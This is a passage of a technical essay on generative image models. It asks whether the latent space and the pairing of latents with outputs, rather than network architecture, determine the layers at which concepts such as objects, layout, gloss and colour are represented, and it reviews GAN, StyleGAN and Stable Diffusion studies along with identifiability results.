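# Do the latent space and its pairing with outputs, rather than the architecture, determine how generative models represent concepts?

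## The claim and the terms it depends on

A generative model is a neural network that produces new examples resembling its training data, such as photographs, speech or text. Most image generators start from a latent vector, a list of numbers usually generated at random, and turn it into a picture through a long series of layers. Researchers can read properties of the future picture, such as "tree" or "smile", from some layers much better than from others. One explanation is that this pattern comes from the latent space, the set of possible latent vectors, and from how those vectors are paired with pictures. On that view, any network that computed the same pairing would show the same pattern. The rival explanation is that the pattern comes from the architecture, the form of the network.

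*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal of training in statistical terms. The examples come from an unknown distribution $p_{\text{data}}$, and the network, with adjustable parameters $\phi$, defines its own distribution $p_\phi$. Training adjusts $\phi$ to reduce some measure of the distance between the two. This goal concerns which outputs appear and how often, but it does not specify which latent vector should produce which output. The main families of models set this pairing in different ways.

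### How four families get from latent to output

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator $G$ takes a random vector $z$ and returns an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image, real or generated, and returns a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the image is to be real. Training solves

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_{\text{prior}}}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))],$$

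where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. With the best possible discriminator in place, the generator's side of the problem amounts to minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric measure of how far apart two distributions lie) between real and generated images. Once training ends, a single pass through $G$ makes an image. Nothing in the formula ties a particular $z$ to a particular image, so the tie forms as a by-product of training.

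A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains an encoder alongside its generator. The encoder, $q_\theta(z|x)$, maps an image $x$ to a small cloud of plausible latents, and the decoder, $p_\phi(x|z)$, maps a latent back to an image. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\theta(z|x)}[\log p_\phi(x|z)] - D_{\text{KL}}(q_\theta(z|x) \,\|\, p_{\text{prior}}(z)).$$

The term on the left rewards faithful reconstruction. The term on the right, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the encoder's distribution over latents for each image moves away from a simple prior, often a Gaussian. To generate an image, one drops the encoder, draws $z$ from the prior and runs the decoder. The encoder and decoder learn together, during training, which latents correspond to which images.

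A normalizing flow is an invertible network. It maps a latent to an image, $x = f_\phi(z)$, and can run backwards to recover $z$ from $x$ exactly, so every image has one latent and every latent one image. Invertibility gives the probability of any image through the change-of-variables formula,

$$\log p_\phi(x) = \log p(z) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f_\phi^{-1}(x)}{\partial x} \right|,$$

in which the last term corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes space around the point. Training maximises this probability on real images. The price is architectural: as Lai and colleagues note, such flows typically need restrictive designs to stay invertible. Some variants replace the stack of invertible layers with an ordinary differential equation.

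Diffusion models begin with destruction. A fixed process mixes an image with more and more Gaussian noise until only noise remains, and a network learns to run the process in reverse. Lai and colleagues trace three separate derivations of the method to a common core, a learned velocity field $v_\phi(x,t)$, which gives the direction in which to move a noisy image $x$ at time $t$. Generation means solving

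$$\frac{dx}{dt} = v_\phi(x,t)$$

from pure noise to a clean image, and the solver calls the same network again at every step. A deterministic sampler always carries the same starting noise to the same image. A stochastic sampler injects fresh noise along the way, so the starting noise alone no longer settles the result. Newer "flow map" models learn the solution of the equation directly and can jump from noise to image in one step.

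### Latents, pairings and couplings

*Generator* here means the single network that produces a GAN's outputs, the decoder of a VAE, or the whole sampling procedure of a diffusion model, including its repeated network calls. The *noise latent* is the random vector from which generation starts, and the *prior* is the fixed distribution it is drawn from, nearly always a Gaussian. The *pairing* is the relation between latents and their outputs. For a trained deterministic generator, it is the function from $z$ to $G(z)$. A model that also takes a text prompt has a separate pairing for each prompt.

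Two generators can have the same output distribution but pair latents with outputs differently. For example, if the prior is a standard Gaussian, $z$ and $-z$ are equally likely. A second generator, $G'(z) = G(-z)$, then produces the same images as $G$ with the same frequencies, but it maps each $z$ to the image that $G$ produces from $-z$. A change in the pairing that preserves both the prior and the output distribution is called a *re-pairing*.

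A finished model's pairing also differs from its *training coupling*, the rule that matches noise samples with data samples during training. Each time it uses an image, standard diffusion training draws new Gaussian noise independent of that image. A deterministic sampler that uses the trained network, however, maps each starting noise sample to one image.

### Two latents inside one system

The phrase "latent space" can mislead without a qualifier, as in the case of latent diffusion, the design behind Stable Diffusion. Developers build such a system in two stages, which the blog post *Generative modelling in latent space* describes. They first train an autoencoder, which has an encoder that compresses an image into a compact code and a decoder that restores the image from the code. Then they freeze the encoder and train a diffusion model on the codes. The code is the *autoencoder latent*.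 In many systems it is a deterministic function of the image rather than the random variable that the statistical origin of "latent" would suggest.

In an example from Schaerf (2025), *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, the code is a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers at each position. The decoder turns these 16,384 numbers into a 256 × 256 colour picture, which takes 196,608 numbers. The diffusion model starts from a noise latent, 16,384 numbers drawn from a fixed prior that doesn't depend on the pictures. It ends with an autoencoder latent, 16,384 numbers that encode a picture and whose distribution depends on the images and the encoder. Both arrays have the same shape and are called "latent", but a developer who swaps in a different autoencoder changes what the diffusion model has to produce and may leave the noise prior unchanged. An experiment that "changes the latent space" can therefore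 change either the noise prior or the autoencoder's latent space, and these are quite different experiments.

Schaerf considers two further candidates for the term "latent space", the embedding of the text prompt and the activations of the network's inner layers, and judges each by how perturbing it changes the image. Any Gaussian noise gave a sensible picture, but moving away from a given noise sample soon led to a completely different picture, and the noise affected only the composition. If that holds generally, the noise latent of a text-to-image model has little effect on whether the picture contains a dog, because the prompt determines that.

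The autoencoder latent is harder to characterise. Schaerf found it neither smooth nor organised, whereas *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latent space of visual generators as relatively smooth, with coherent pictures at the points between two codes. Schaerf's judgement rests on a few example disturbances, and Yu and colleagues' on a general description of VAE-style training. Autoencoders also vary, so I would not expect a single answer to fit them all. In language models, Yu and colleagues explain, "latent space" instead means the hidden states of the layers.

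### Concepts, layers and depth profiles

*Architecture* means the form of the network, including whether its layers are convolutions or transformer blocks, how many there are, how wide they are, and whether skip connections carry information past some of them. It does not include the data, the training objective or the learned weights. Most diffusion models use one of two architectures. A *U-Net* shrinks its feature maps in stages and then enlarges them, with skip connections from the first half to the second. A *diffusion transformer* (DiT) is a plain stack of transformer blocks. An architecture can make a network more likely to learn some solutions than others, even when the data permit either. This tendency is called an *inductive bias*, and it can also come from the training method.

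A *concept* is a property of the output that people can name and label, such as an object, an attribute or a layout. The overview *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) describes early GAN work that used an encoder to map labelled images into the latent space, found a "concept vector" for an attribute such as smiling or wearing a hat, and added multiples of that vector to a latent to influence the generator's output. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) formalises the idea by writing the data as $X = f(Z)$, where $f$ can be arbitrarily nonlinear, and locating a concept in an affine subspace of the space of $Z$, that is, among the points that satisfy certain linear conditions. An "atomic" concept needs only one condition, which a single vector defines. This $Z$ is an idealised space of underlying factors and need not match the noise latent of any actual generator.

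A *concept representation* is the set of activations at a given layer that researchers can use to read or change the concept. To read it, they train a *probe*, a simple classifier or regression that takes the activations as input. To test whether the activations affect the output, they perform an *intervention*, which means editing the activations and checking whether the concept in the picture changes. A concept's *depth profile* is the curve that shows how strongly each layer represents it, from first to last.

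*An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024) reports profiles of this kind for the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 2.1. The experiment measured how well a regression could predict 45 dimensions of human similarity judgements about objects from the activations of each block, at a noise level of 20%. Colours tended to be predictable from shallower layers, while most other concepts peaked at the second up-sampling block, in the half of the network that increases resolution. Apart from those for red, green and yellow, the curves differed little. A concept can therefore have a characteristic depth that it shares with most other concepts, and a theory of depth profiles needs to explain this shared peak at least as much as the differences between concepts.

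### Three meanings of "emergence"

Papers on generative models use "emergence" for events along three axes. In a diffusion model, $h_{\ell,t,s}$ can denote the activations at layer $\ell$ and denoising step $t$ after $s$ training updates. The claim about depth profiles concerns only $\ell$, the layers at which a concept appears during a single forward pass of a fully trained network.

Much of the literature varies $t$ instead. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, examined Stable Diffusion v1.4 near the start, middle and end of a 50-step sampling run. They could predict the rough layout of the final image from activations before the first step was complete. Their interventions could change the layout early on, the style in the middle, and only minor texture details near the end. They took activations from three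 blocks in and around the narrowest part of the U-Net, so the experiment shows when a concept becomes available, but only roughly where in the network.

*ConceptWeaver* (2026) followed the concept "glasses" through sampling in three models, Wan2.2, Flux and Stable Diffusion 3. In each, the concept's influence was weak and diffuse in the early, noisy steps, and the last steps refined texture, lighting and overall coherence. The paper treats these stages as a property of flow-based models in general rather than of one architecture. This claim is about time, though it sounds much like the one about layers. The evidence here covers only one concept, and all three models use transformers.

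The remaining axis is training. Based on a synthetic toy task and text-to-image models, *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) hypothesises that generative models acquire capabilities suddenly during training, and that ordinary prompts may fail to bring them out.

A GAN makes the whole image in one pass, so it has no denoising steps. A diffusion model runs its $L$ layers $T$ times. One could treat the full run as a single network $L \times T$ layers deep, but its layers would repeat the same weights at every step. Findings about the denoising step $t$ do not carry over to the layer $\ell$ without further argument.

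### The argument in four steps

With these terms in place, the claim takes the form of an argument:

1. Concepts appear at characteristic depths in a generator.
2. The data and the latent space fix the pairing, whatever the architecture.
3. The pairing fixes what the hidden layers represent.
4. So a change of latent space or pairing should move the depth profile, and a change of architecture should not.

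No published paper appears to prove or refute this argument as a whole, so the evidence has to come from work on its parts.

Two of the premises face difficulties even before any experiment. The data and the prior cannot fix the pairing by themselves, because $G(z)$ and $G(-z)$ fit both equally well. The objective, the training coupling or an inductive bias must select one pairing. If an inductive bias of the architecture does this, then the architecture helps determine the pairing, which the premise was supposed to rule out.

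The step from the pairing to the hidden layers has a similar gap. Suppose a generator consists of two parts, $G = f_2 \circ f_1$, with the hidden layer between them. For any invertible transformation $A$,

$$f_2 \circ f_1 = (f_2 \circ A^{-1}) \circ (A \circ f_1),$$

so the same pairing is compatible with many different hidden layers. Some choices of $A$ merely rotate the activations and would make no difference to a linear probe. Others would scramble them so thoroughly that a simple probe found nothing. The premise can still hold in practice, but only if training reliably leads different networks to similar intermediate stages.

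The conclusion also has a stronger and a weaker form. In the strong form, architecture is irrelevant, and every network that can compute the pairing ends up with the same depth profile after adjusting for the number of layers. One well-controlled comparison of two architectures with the same pairing but different depth profiles would refute the strong form. Schaerf reports that layers play different roles in different diffusion models, but those models differ in more than their architecture.

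The weak form of the claim is that architecture matters, but less than the latent space and the pairing do. This is more plausible than the strong form but much harder to test, because it compares the sizes of two effects, and those sizes depend on which changes are tested. Replacing a U-Net with a DiT changes the architecture more than adding a few layers does, and a re-pairing can be as mild as a change of sign or as drastic as a random shuffle.

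### The nearest published statement

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Sapienza University of Rome, comes close to the idea behind the claim. It observes that two networks can place "cat" at entirely different coordinates while both put cats near dogs and far from vehicles. The thesis attributes the shared arrangement to "intrinsic" factors (the data and the task objective) and the coordinates to "extrinsic" factors such as architecture, starting weights and optimiser. According to the thesis, architecture parameterizes semantic structure, but "it does not determine what structure exists".

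Maiorca illustrates the distinction with a small experiment that compares five separate trainings of an autoencoder on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The comparison uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. The analysis shows nearly the same clusters every time when it is fitted to each network separately, but severe misalignment when it is fitted to one network and applied to the others. Because the five runs differ only in how optimisation went, the experiment shows the effect of the training run but does not test the effect of architecture.

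For architecture, the thesis relies on another kind of evidence. Methods that translate between the representations of different networks work, and they would fail if architecture determined the structure of those representations. Other researchers caution that parts of two networks can be joined successfully even when their representations are not alike. Maiorca acknowledges this and replies that most of the thesis's tests either don't train the join or measure the geometry directly.

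This position differs considerably from the claim about generators. Maiorca names the data and the task as the determining factors and gives no role to a noise latent or its pairing with outputs. One chapter describes steering a text-to-image generator, but Maiorca limits the claim about convergence to discriminative objectives, such as classification, and to networks with enough capacity. This restriction matters because a classifier can discard lighting, pose and the texture of grass once it has recognised the dog, whereas a generator has to produce all of them. Maiorca also concedes that the link from shared meaning to shared geometry still lacks a formal theory. Finally, the thesis is about how concepts lie relative to one another within a representation, while a depth profile records the layer at which they appear. Two networks could arrange cats, dogs and vehicles in the same way but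 at different depths.

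## How concepts are located in the layers of a generator

The argument begins with the observation that concepts appear at characteristic depths in a generator. Researchers check this mainly by comparing single units with the objects in the picture, training a probe on each layer, or changing the activations and observing how the picture changes. These methods measure different things, so a concept may appear strongest at different layers depending on the method.

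### Matching single units to objects

The best-known early attempt is *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), published when GANs were the leading image generators. Bau and colleagues studied Progressive GANs trained on LSUN, a collection of photographs sorted by type of scene, such as kitchens, bedrooms and churches. Each layer of these convolutional networks outputs a stack of feature maps, which are grids of numbers that correspond to positions in the picture. They treated each map as one *unit* and asked whether some units become active exactly where the picture will contain a particular kind of object, such as a tree.

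They first generated images from random latents and ran a segmentation network on each image to mark the pixels that belong to a concept $c$. They then enlarged the feature map of a unit $u$ to the size of the image and marked the positions where its activation exceeded a threshold. This gives two masks for each latent $z$: $M_u(z)$ for the unit and $S_c(z)$ for the concept. The score is the *intersection over union* (IoU),

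$$\text{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,|M_u(z) \cap S_c(z)|}{\mathbb{E}_z\,|M_u(z) \cup S_c(z)|},$$

the average area that the masks share, divided by the average area that at least one of them covers. Suppose a unit marks 100 pixels and 60 of them fall on a table of 80 pixels. The masks share 60 pixels and together cover 120, so the score is 0.5. Bau and colleagues chose each threshold on separate images, at the level that made the unit's mask most informative about the concept's mask.

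The segmentation network could recognise 336 classes of object, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. One unit in the third layer of a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables, although the tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint. In the fourth layer of a living-room generator, 65 of the 512 units matched sofas. When Bau and colleagues compared scene types, they set a fairly low threshold for a match, requiring a unit to score above 0.05 and classify more than 75% of the pixels correctly.

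They compared units across the layers of a living-room image generator with 14 convolutional layers. Almost no units in layer 1 matched an object, except for two with a bias towards the ceiling. Many units in layers 4 to 7 matched objects or parts of objects, and the variety of objects was greatest in layers 4 to 6. From layer 10 onwards, units mostly matched materials, edges and colours.

Grid size may explain part of this curve. A Progressive GAN that produces 256 × 256 images starts from a 4 × 4 grid and doubles it six times, with two layers at each size. In layer 1, each cell corresponds to a block of 64 × 64 pixels, so a unit can outline a ceiling but hardly a lamp. Coarse grids cannot explain why object units become rarer again in the later layers, where the grids are fine enough for units to outline small objects.

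Bau and colleagues also compared their automatic labels with human ones. For each of the 512 units in layer 4 of a living-room generator, five to nine people described the regions that activated it most. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions shared a word. The automatic method confidently labelled 154 of these, and most raters accepted the label for 149 of them. It missed the other 47. One of those activated on the white bars at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures, for which the segmentation network had no label.

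A fixed vocabulary therefore leaves out some of what a layer represents. Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) avoided using one in *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*. They shifted the latents of another GAN, BigGAN, in 1,280 directions and asked people to describe the visible changes in their own words. Of the concepts that came up more than 20 times, 32% were objects, 48% were attributes such as "warmer", and 20% concerned geometry. A segmentation network trained on objects, parts and materials would miss most of the attributes and all of the geometry.

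A layer can also represent a concept through a combination of many units, none of which matches the object well on its own. Rotating the activations can turn a single "sofa unit" into such a combination without changing a linear probe's accuracy, so a layer with few matching units may still represent the concept.

### Switching units off and on

A unit can match trees perfectly without having any effect on them. To test for an effect, Bau and colleagues cut the generator in two at the layer of interest, so that $r = h(z)$ are the activations there and $x = f(r)$ is the picture. They *ablated* a set of units $U$ by setting their activations to zero, which gives a picture $x_a$. They *inserted* the units by setting them to a constant, the average activation at places where the object occurs, which gives a picture $x_i$. The average causal effect is

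$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)],$$

where $s_c$ indicates whether the segmentation network finds the concept at the affected positions. Objects usually depended on several units at once, and there are far too many possible sets to try. Bau and colleagues instead gave every unit a weight between 0 and 1, adjusted the weights by gradient descent to increase the effect, penalised large weights, and kept the top 20 units.

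Bau and colleagues ablated 20 of the 512 units in a generator of conference room images. Depending on which units they chose, this removed most of the people, curtains or windows. Tables and chairs became smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared, and in a generator of bedrooms, windows were hard to remove too. They suspect that an object is hard to remove when the training data rarely shows the scene without it, as with chairs in conference rooms. Failing to remove an object is therefore weak evidence that the layer doesn't represent it. A successful ablation should still be compared with ablating random units, because damage to any 20 units might change the picture. Bau and colleagues made this comparison when they removed 20 units responsible for visible flaws. This lowered a standard measure of distance from real photographs from 43.16 to 27.14, whereas removing 20 random units left it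 at 43.17.

Whether a concept appears in the image also depends on the layers after an intervention. Bau and colleagues activated the same 20 "door" units in layer 4 of a church generator at different positions. On buildings, this produced a door whose size, style and orientation suited the wall. In the sky or on trees, it produced no visible change. The disturbance grew through the network and peaked at layer 12, with a larger effect on buildings than near trees or sky. An intervention at layer 4 can therefore show that activations there influence doors in the image, but not that layer 4 alone determines whether a door appears. The layer-by-layer curve in *GAN Dissection* is based on counts of matching units, not interventions, so it does not show how causal effect changes with depth.

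### Reading a concept with a probe

A linear probe uses all the units of a layer together. The researcher generates many pictures, labels each one for the concept and records the layer's activations. The researcher then fits the probe by giving each unit a weight, so that the weighted sum separates pictures with the concept from those without it. The probe's accuracy on new pictures gives one point on the depth profile, and repeating the procedure at the other layers gives the rest. Because the probe can combine units freely, it can detect a concept that sits in one unit or in a mixture of fifty.

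High probe accuracy shows that a simple readout can recover the concept from that layer. The information can still be present when accuracy is low because, as Bau and colleagues point out, the activations $r$ contain everything needed to produce the picture, and so to work out whether a tree is visible in it. In a Progressive GAN this is true of every layer, including the first, since the latent enters only at the start. Probe accuracy across the layers of such a network therefore describes how they encode a concept, but cannot identify the layer at which the information arrives.

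High accuracy also doesn't show that the generator uses the information a probe reads. Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019), in *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, trained linear classifiers to predict scene attributes from the latents of a bedroom generator. Even the worst classifier, for the attribute "railroad", was right 72.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Bedrooms don't contain railroads, but the network that supplied the labels had given some bedrooms higher railroad scores than others, and the classifier learned to predict those meaningless differences. Experiments with probes need safeguards against this.

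### The order of properties in StyleGAN

Yang and colleagues responded by combining the classifier with an intervention. Their main subject was StyleGAN, which differs from a Progressive GAN in how the latent enters. A small network first turns $z$ into an intermediate vector $w$. Each layer $\ell$ then receives its own linear transformation of that vector,

$$y^{(\ell)} = A^{(\ell)} w + b^{(\ell)}.$$

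An experimenter can therefore change the latent's contribution at one layer and leave it alone at all the others.

They trained a StyleGAN on a mixture of bedrooms, living rooms and dining rooms, generated 500,000 pictures, and scored each picture for layout, scene category, 102 attributes and colour. Layout meant the position of the line where two walls meet, relative to the centre of the picture. For each property $i$, they took the 2,000 pictures with the highest scores and the 2,000 with the lowest, and trained a linear classifier to separate the latents of the two groups. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, $n_i$, should strengthen the property. To check, they moved $K = 1{,}000$ new latents along it by a fixed step $\lambda = 2$ and scored the pictures again:

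$$\Delta s_i = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(F_i(G(z^k + \lambda n_i)) - F_i(G(z^k)),\, 0\big),$$

where $F_i$ is the scoring network for the property. A direction that merely predicts scores without controlling anything in the picture should produce little increase. For the analysis by layer, they applied the shift to $y^{(\ell)}$ at selected layers instead of to $z$.

Four kinds of property responded best at four successive groups of layers. As a check, 20 people looked at pictures altered at each group of layers and chose the group that suited each kind of change. The grid sizes in the table follow from StyleGAN's design, which has two layers at each size.

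| Kind of property | Layers (of 14) | Grid size | Participants who chose these layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 0–1 | 4 × 4 | 95% |
| Objects | 2–5 | 8 × 8 and 16 × 16 | 90% |
| Scene attributes | 6–11 | 32 × 32 to 128 × 128 | 85% |
| Colour scheme | 12–13 | 256 × 256 | 75% |

Most of the remaining choices were for a neighbouring group of layers. For example, a quarter of the participants preferred layers 6 to 11 for colour. When Yang and colleagues shifted the latent towards "indoor lighting" at all layers, the furniture changed as well. Shifting it only at layers 6 to 11 changed the lighting but not the furniture.

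They also tested BigGAN, which likewise feeds the latent to all 12 of its layers. They compared only the lower six layers with the upper six, and only for attributes, which responded best in the upper six. This agrees with the StyleGAN results but does not test the order of layout, objects and colour.

### Whether the order is built into the network

The order could follow from StyleGAN's design. At the last two layers, only a few small convolutions remain before the output, and $y^{(\ell)}$ acts on whole feature maps rather than on chosen positions, so a change there can recolour the picture but can hardly move a wall. On the 4 × 4 grid, each cell influences a large part of the room, so almost any change affects the layout. A test by Yang and colleagues fits this explanation. They shifted the latent at layers 0 and 1 along four directions, for layout, objects, indoor lighting and colour.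 Only the layout changed each time, so the kind of change depended on the layer where the latent entered rather than on what the direction represented.

Yang and colleagues treated the latent code itself as the representation, so they did not measure a depth profile of activations. The activations of a StyleGAN layer are $h_\ell = F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}, y^{(\ell)})$. Changing the latent input $y^{(\ell)}$ leaves all earlier activations unchanged, so the experiment shows at which layers new latent input can still alter the colour scheme. It does not show that the earlier activations lack information about colour. A probe might well find some, because the same $w$ enters at every layer.

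Yang and colleagues could not run their layer-by-layer analysis on Progressive GANs, because the latent enters only at the first layer. But Bau and colleagues counted units in a Progressive GAN and found objects in the middle layers and materials and colours in the late ones, so that part of the order does not require feeding in the latent at every layer. Resolution remains a possible cause, because a Progressive GAN's grids grow in the same way as StyleGAN's. A network whose grid stays the same size throughout, such as a DiT, would make a better comparison.

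Bau and colleagues varied the architecture slightly. They first gave the discriminator, which is not part of the finished generator, statistics about whole batches of images. This increased the variety of matched concepts by more than 40%. Normalising the generator's activations at every pixel then raised by 19% the number of layer 4 units that matched a concept. So the number of object units at a given layer depends on both the network's design and its training. Both changes also made the images more realistic. The counts cover only layer 4, so they don't show whether the peak moved.

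### Gloss in a recent StyleGAN

A dataset with known properties removes the need for imperfect labelling networks. For *Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering*, Jimenez-Navarro, Masia and Serrano (2026) made 10,080 painterly pictures of single objects that combine 20 shapes, four illuminations, seven levels of gloss, six colours and three styles (charcoal, ink pen and oil). They trained a StyleGAN2 on the pictures without the labels, froze it, and trained an encoder that turns a picture into 16 vectors, one for each layer's latent input.

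For each layer they computed how much its vector $X$ reveals about one property $Y$, such as gloss, when the remaining properties $R$ are already known:

$$\text{Corr\_MI}(X; Y \mid R) = I(X; Y \mid R) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{perm}}\big[I(X; Y_{\text{perm}} \mid R)\big].$$

The conditional mutual information $I(X; Y \mid R)$ is how much knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$ when $R$ is already known. Estimates from limited data can be positive even when the true value is zero. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels, measured this spurious information and subtracted it from their estimates.

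Geometry and illumination were located in layers 0 to 5, gloss in layer 6, style in layer 8 and colour in layers 9 to 15. A linear regression on the layer 6 vectors ranked the pictures by gloss almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.97. In another test, a linear model was trained to predict gloss from all 16 vectors, and then the vectors were shuffled one layer at a time. Shuffling layer 6 reduced accuracy the most, so that layer carried information about gloss that the others could not replace.

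This is the most exact localisation among the GAN studies, but, as in the work of Yang and colleagues, the measured vectors are inputs to the layers, not activations. In ordinary sampling, StyleGAN2 sends the same $w$ to every layer. The layers receive separate vectors here only because the encoder computes them separately, from feature maps of different resolutions. The scores therefore depend both on which layers of the frozen generator can render gloss and on how the encoder distributes information among its outputs. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues hypothesise that the order arises from the information the generator needs at each stage of synthesis.

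In the two StyleGAN studies, illumination is controlled in the early layers for painted objects, but Yang and colleagues changed indoor lighting best at layers 6 to 11 of 14. The two properties have little in common except the name. For a single object, illumination includes the direction of the light, which determines the shading of the whole shape. In a room, it is closer to a general impression of brightness and warmth. Still, the comparison makes it doubtful that a concept with a single everyday name has one fixed depth, even within one family of architectures.

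The training data, and not only the architecture, influenced whether gloss became a separate property of the latent space. In an older dataset, each level of gloss came from a different hand-painted sphere with its own brushwork. A preliminary run on that dataset showed early signs of grouping pictures by brushstroke instead of gloss, so Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues rebuilt the data to prevent this.

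### A shared peak in Stable Diffusion

In the regressions on Stable Diffusion 2.1 in *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models*, the layer profiles differed much less between concepts than in the GAN studies, and most concepts peaked at the second up-sampling block. The same block scored best in a separate test, which used people's choices of the odd one out among three pictures. The researchers compared the network's activations for the three pictures to determine which one it would pick. At the best layer, its picks matched people's choices 43.29% of the time. Guessing would give about 33%, and disagreement among people limits the highest possible score to about 67%. A learned linear transformation of the activations raised the agreement without changing the pattern across layers.

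Differences in method partly explain the contrast with the GANs. The researchers averaged each block's activations over all positions, which discards most information about layout. Their 45 dimensions came from judgements about how similar objects are, so the set includes no room layouts or lighting conditions, which might have peaked in other blocks. A GAN's first layer receives random numbers, but this U-Net received photographs with 20% noise, which still showed most of their content. The experiment therefore measured how the network represents an existing picture, not how it builds one from a noise latent.

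A U-Net still helps separate the effect of depth from that of resolution, because it passes through each grid size twice, once on the way down and once on the way up. If grid size alone determined how readable a concept is, concepts would be equally readable in both halves. Readability peaked on the way up for most concepts, so resolution cannot be the whole explanation, though it may be part of it. The exceptions to this shared peak were a few colours, which were more readable at the shallower blocks, where the grids are finer. Colour was also associated with the finest grid in StyleGAN.

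Earlier studies of diffusion models without text prompts had found the most semantic information at the bottleneck, the narrowest part of the U-Net. The researchers speculate that Stable Diffusion differs because its training data are much more varied. If so, a change in the data moved the most semantic information to a different layer within the same general architecture, which would support the claim that architecture matters less. They did not test this, and also suggested that the U-Net's structure might affect the result.

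The evidence therefore supports only a modest version of the first premise, in which layers differ in how easily concepts can be detected or controlled in them, and colour often behaves differently from objects. Studies have not generally found that each concept has its own characteristic depth, and some of the clearest orderings of concepts by layer come from networks whose design favours such orderings.

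### Changes over denoising steps and over training

Tinaz and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a vector of activations as the sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They labelled each entry with the objects it overlapped in generated pictures, then used the labels to predict where the nouns of a prompt would appear. Predictions from the bottleneck at the first denoising step overlapped the final objects with an average IoU of about 0.26, and the scores levelled off by the middle of the process. These scores were compared across denoising steps $t$ at a fixed layer, so they do not show how concepts vary with depth. All three blocks they examined could be used to predict the composition, without strong specialisation, though the bottleneck did worst because its grid is coarse. Interventions at the bottleneck had to be strong, probably in part because skip connections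 carried the original information past it. They hypothesise that the diffusion objective matters more than the architecture, and so expect similar concepts in a DiT, but they tested only a U-Net. Their hypothesis also concerns which concepts a model learns, not the layers at which they appear.

*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* relates how fast a diffusion model learns a concept to a property of the training data called *concept signal*. The training images, 32 × 32 pixels each, come from a known process $\mathcal{G}$ that turns a list of concept values $z$, such as colour and size, into an image. (Here $z$ describes the image and is not a noise latent.) The signal of concept $i$ is $\sigma_i = |\partial \mathcal{G}(z) / \partial z_i|$, or how much the image changes as that concept's value changes. The researchers trained the model on large red, large blue and small red circles and tested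 whether it could produce small blue ones. The model needed fewer updates to get the colour right when the contrast between red and blue was stronger, and fewer to get the size right when the difference in size was larger. The data can therefore control the order in which a model learns concepts. But the learning curves come from classifiers applied to finished images, so they don't show which layers represent a concept, whether the model learns it early or late in training.

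## What determines which latent produces which output

The second premise of the argument is that the data and the latent space determine the pairing, whatever the architecture. The generators $G(z)$ and $G(-z)$ are a counterexample, but a minor one, because linear probes can recover the same concepts equally well from $z$ and $-z$. A weaker version of the premise would still be useful if all other alternative pairings made as little difference. Some make much more, and what rules them out depends on the family of models.

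### Pairings and re-pairings

Two deterministic generators have the same pairing if $G_1(z) = G_2(z)$ for all latents $z$, except perhaps a set with probability zero. If a generator adds randomness, as a diffusion model with a stochastic sampler does, the pairing is the conditional distribution $p(x|z)$, the probability of each output given the latent. The output distribution contains less information than the pairing. For example, it gives the probability that a picture contains a tree, but not which latents produce pictures with trees.

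Suppose that $A$ is an invertible map from the latent space to itself that preserves the prior, so that $A(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$. Then for every set of pictures $B$,

$$\Pr[G(A(z)) \in B] = \Pr[A(z) \in G^{-1}(B)] = \Pr[z \in G^{-1}(B)] = \Pr[G(z) \in B],$$

where $G^{-1}(B)$ is the set of latents that $G$ turns into pictures in $B$. The second equality holds because $A$ preserves the prior. The generators $G$ and $G \circ A$ therefore produce every kind of picture equally often, and no number of sample pictures can tell them apart. Yet $G \circ A$ turns $z$ into the picture that $G$ makes from $A(z)$.

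Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, showed that with a fixed prior, the only source of ambiguity is maps of the latent space that preserve the prior, provided that no generator turns two latents into the same output and all the generators cover the same set of outputs. Under these conditions, if $G_a$ and $G_b$ have the same output distribution, then $G_b^{-1} \circ G_a$ must preserve the prior. Their main theorem identifies the ambiguities of a particular model as the prior-preserving maps that also link two generators the model can represent. Restricting the prior, the class of generators, or both can therefore reduce the ambiguity.

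How precisely the data determine the latent behind each output depends on the generator and the prior. With a linear generator and a standard Gaussian prior, the data determine the latents only up to rotation. If the independent latents are instead non-Gaussian and the model must learn their exact distributions, only their order and scale remain undetermined. *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025) describes the latents of general deep models, in which both the generator and the prior are free, as determined only up to a smooth invertible map with a smooth inverse.

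Under the theorem, the architecture may affect the pairing, because it determines which generators a network can represent. An architecture that cannot represent $G \circ A$ rules out that re-pairing.

### The impossibility theorem

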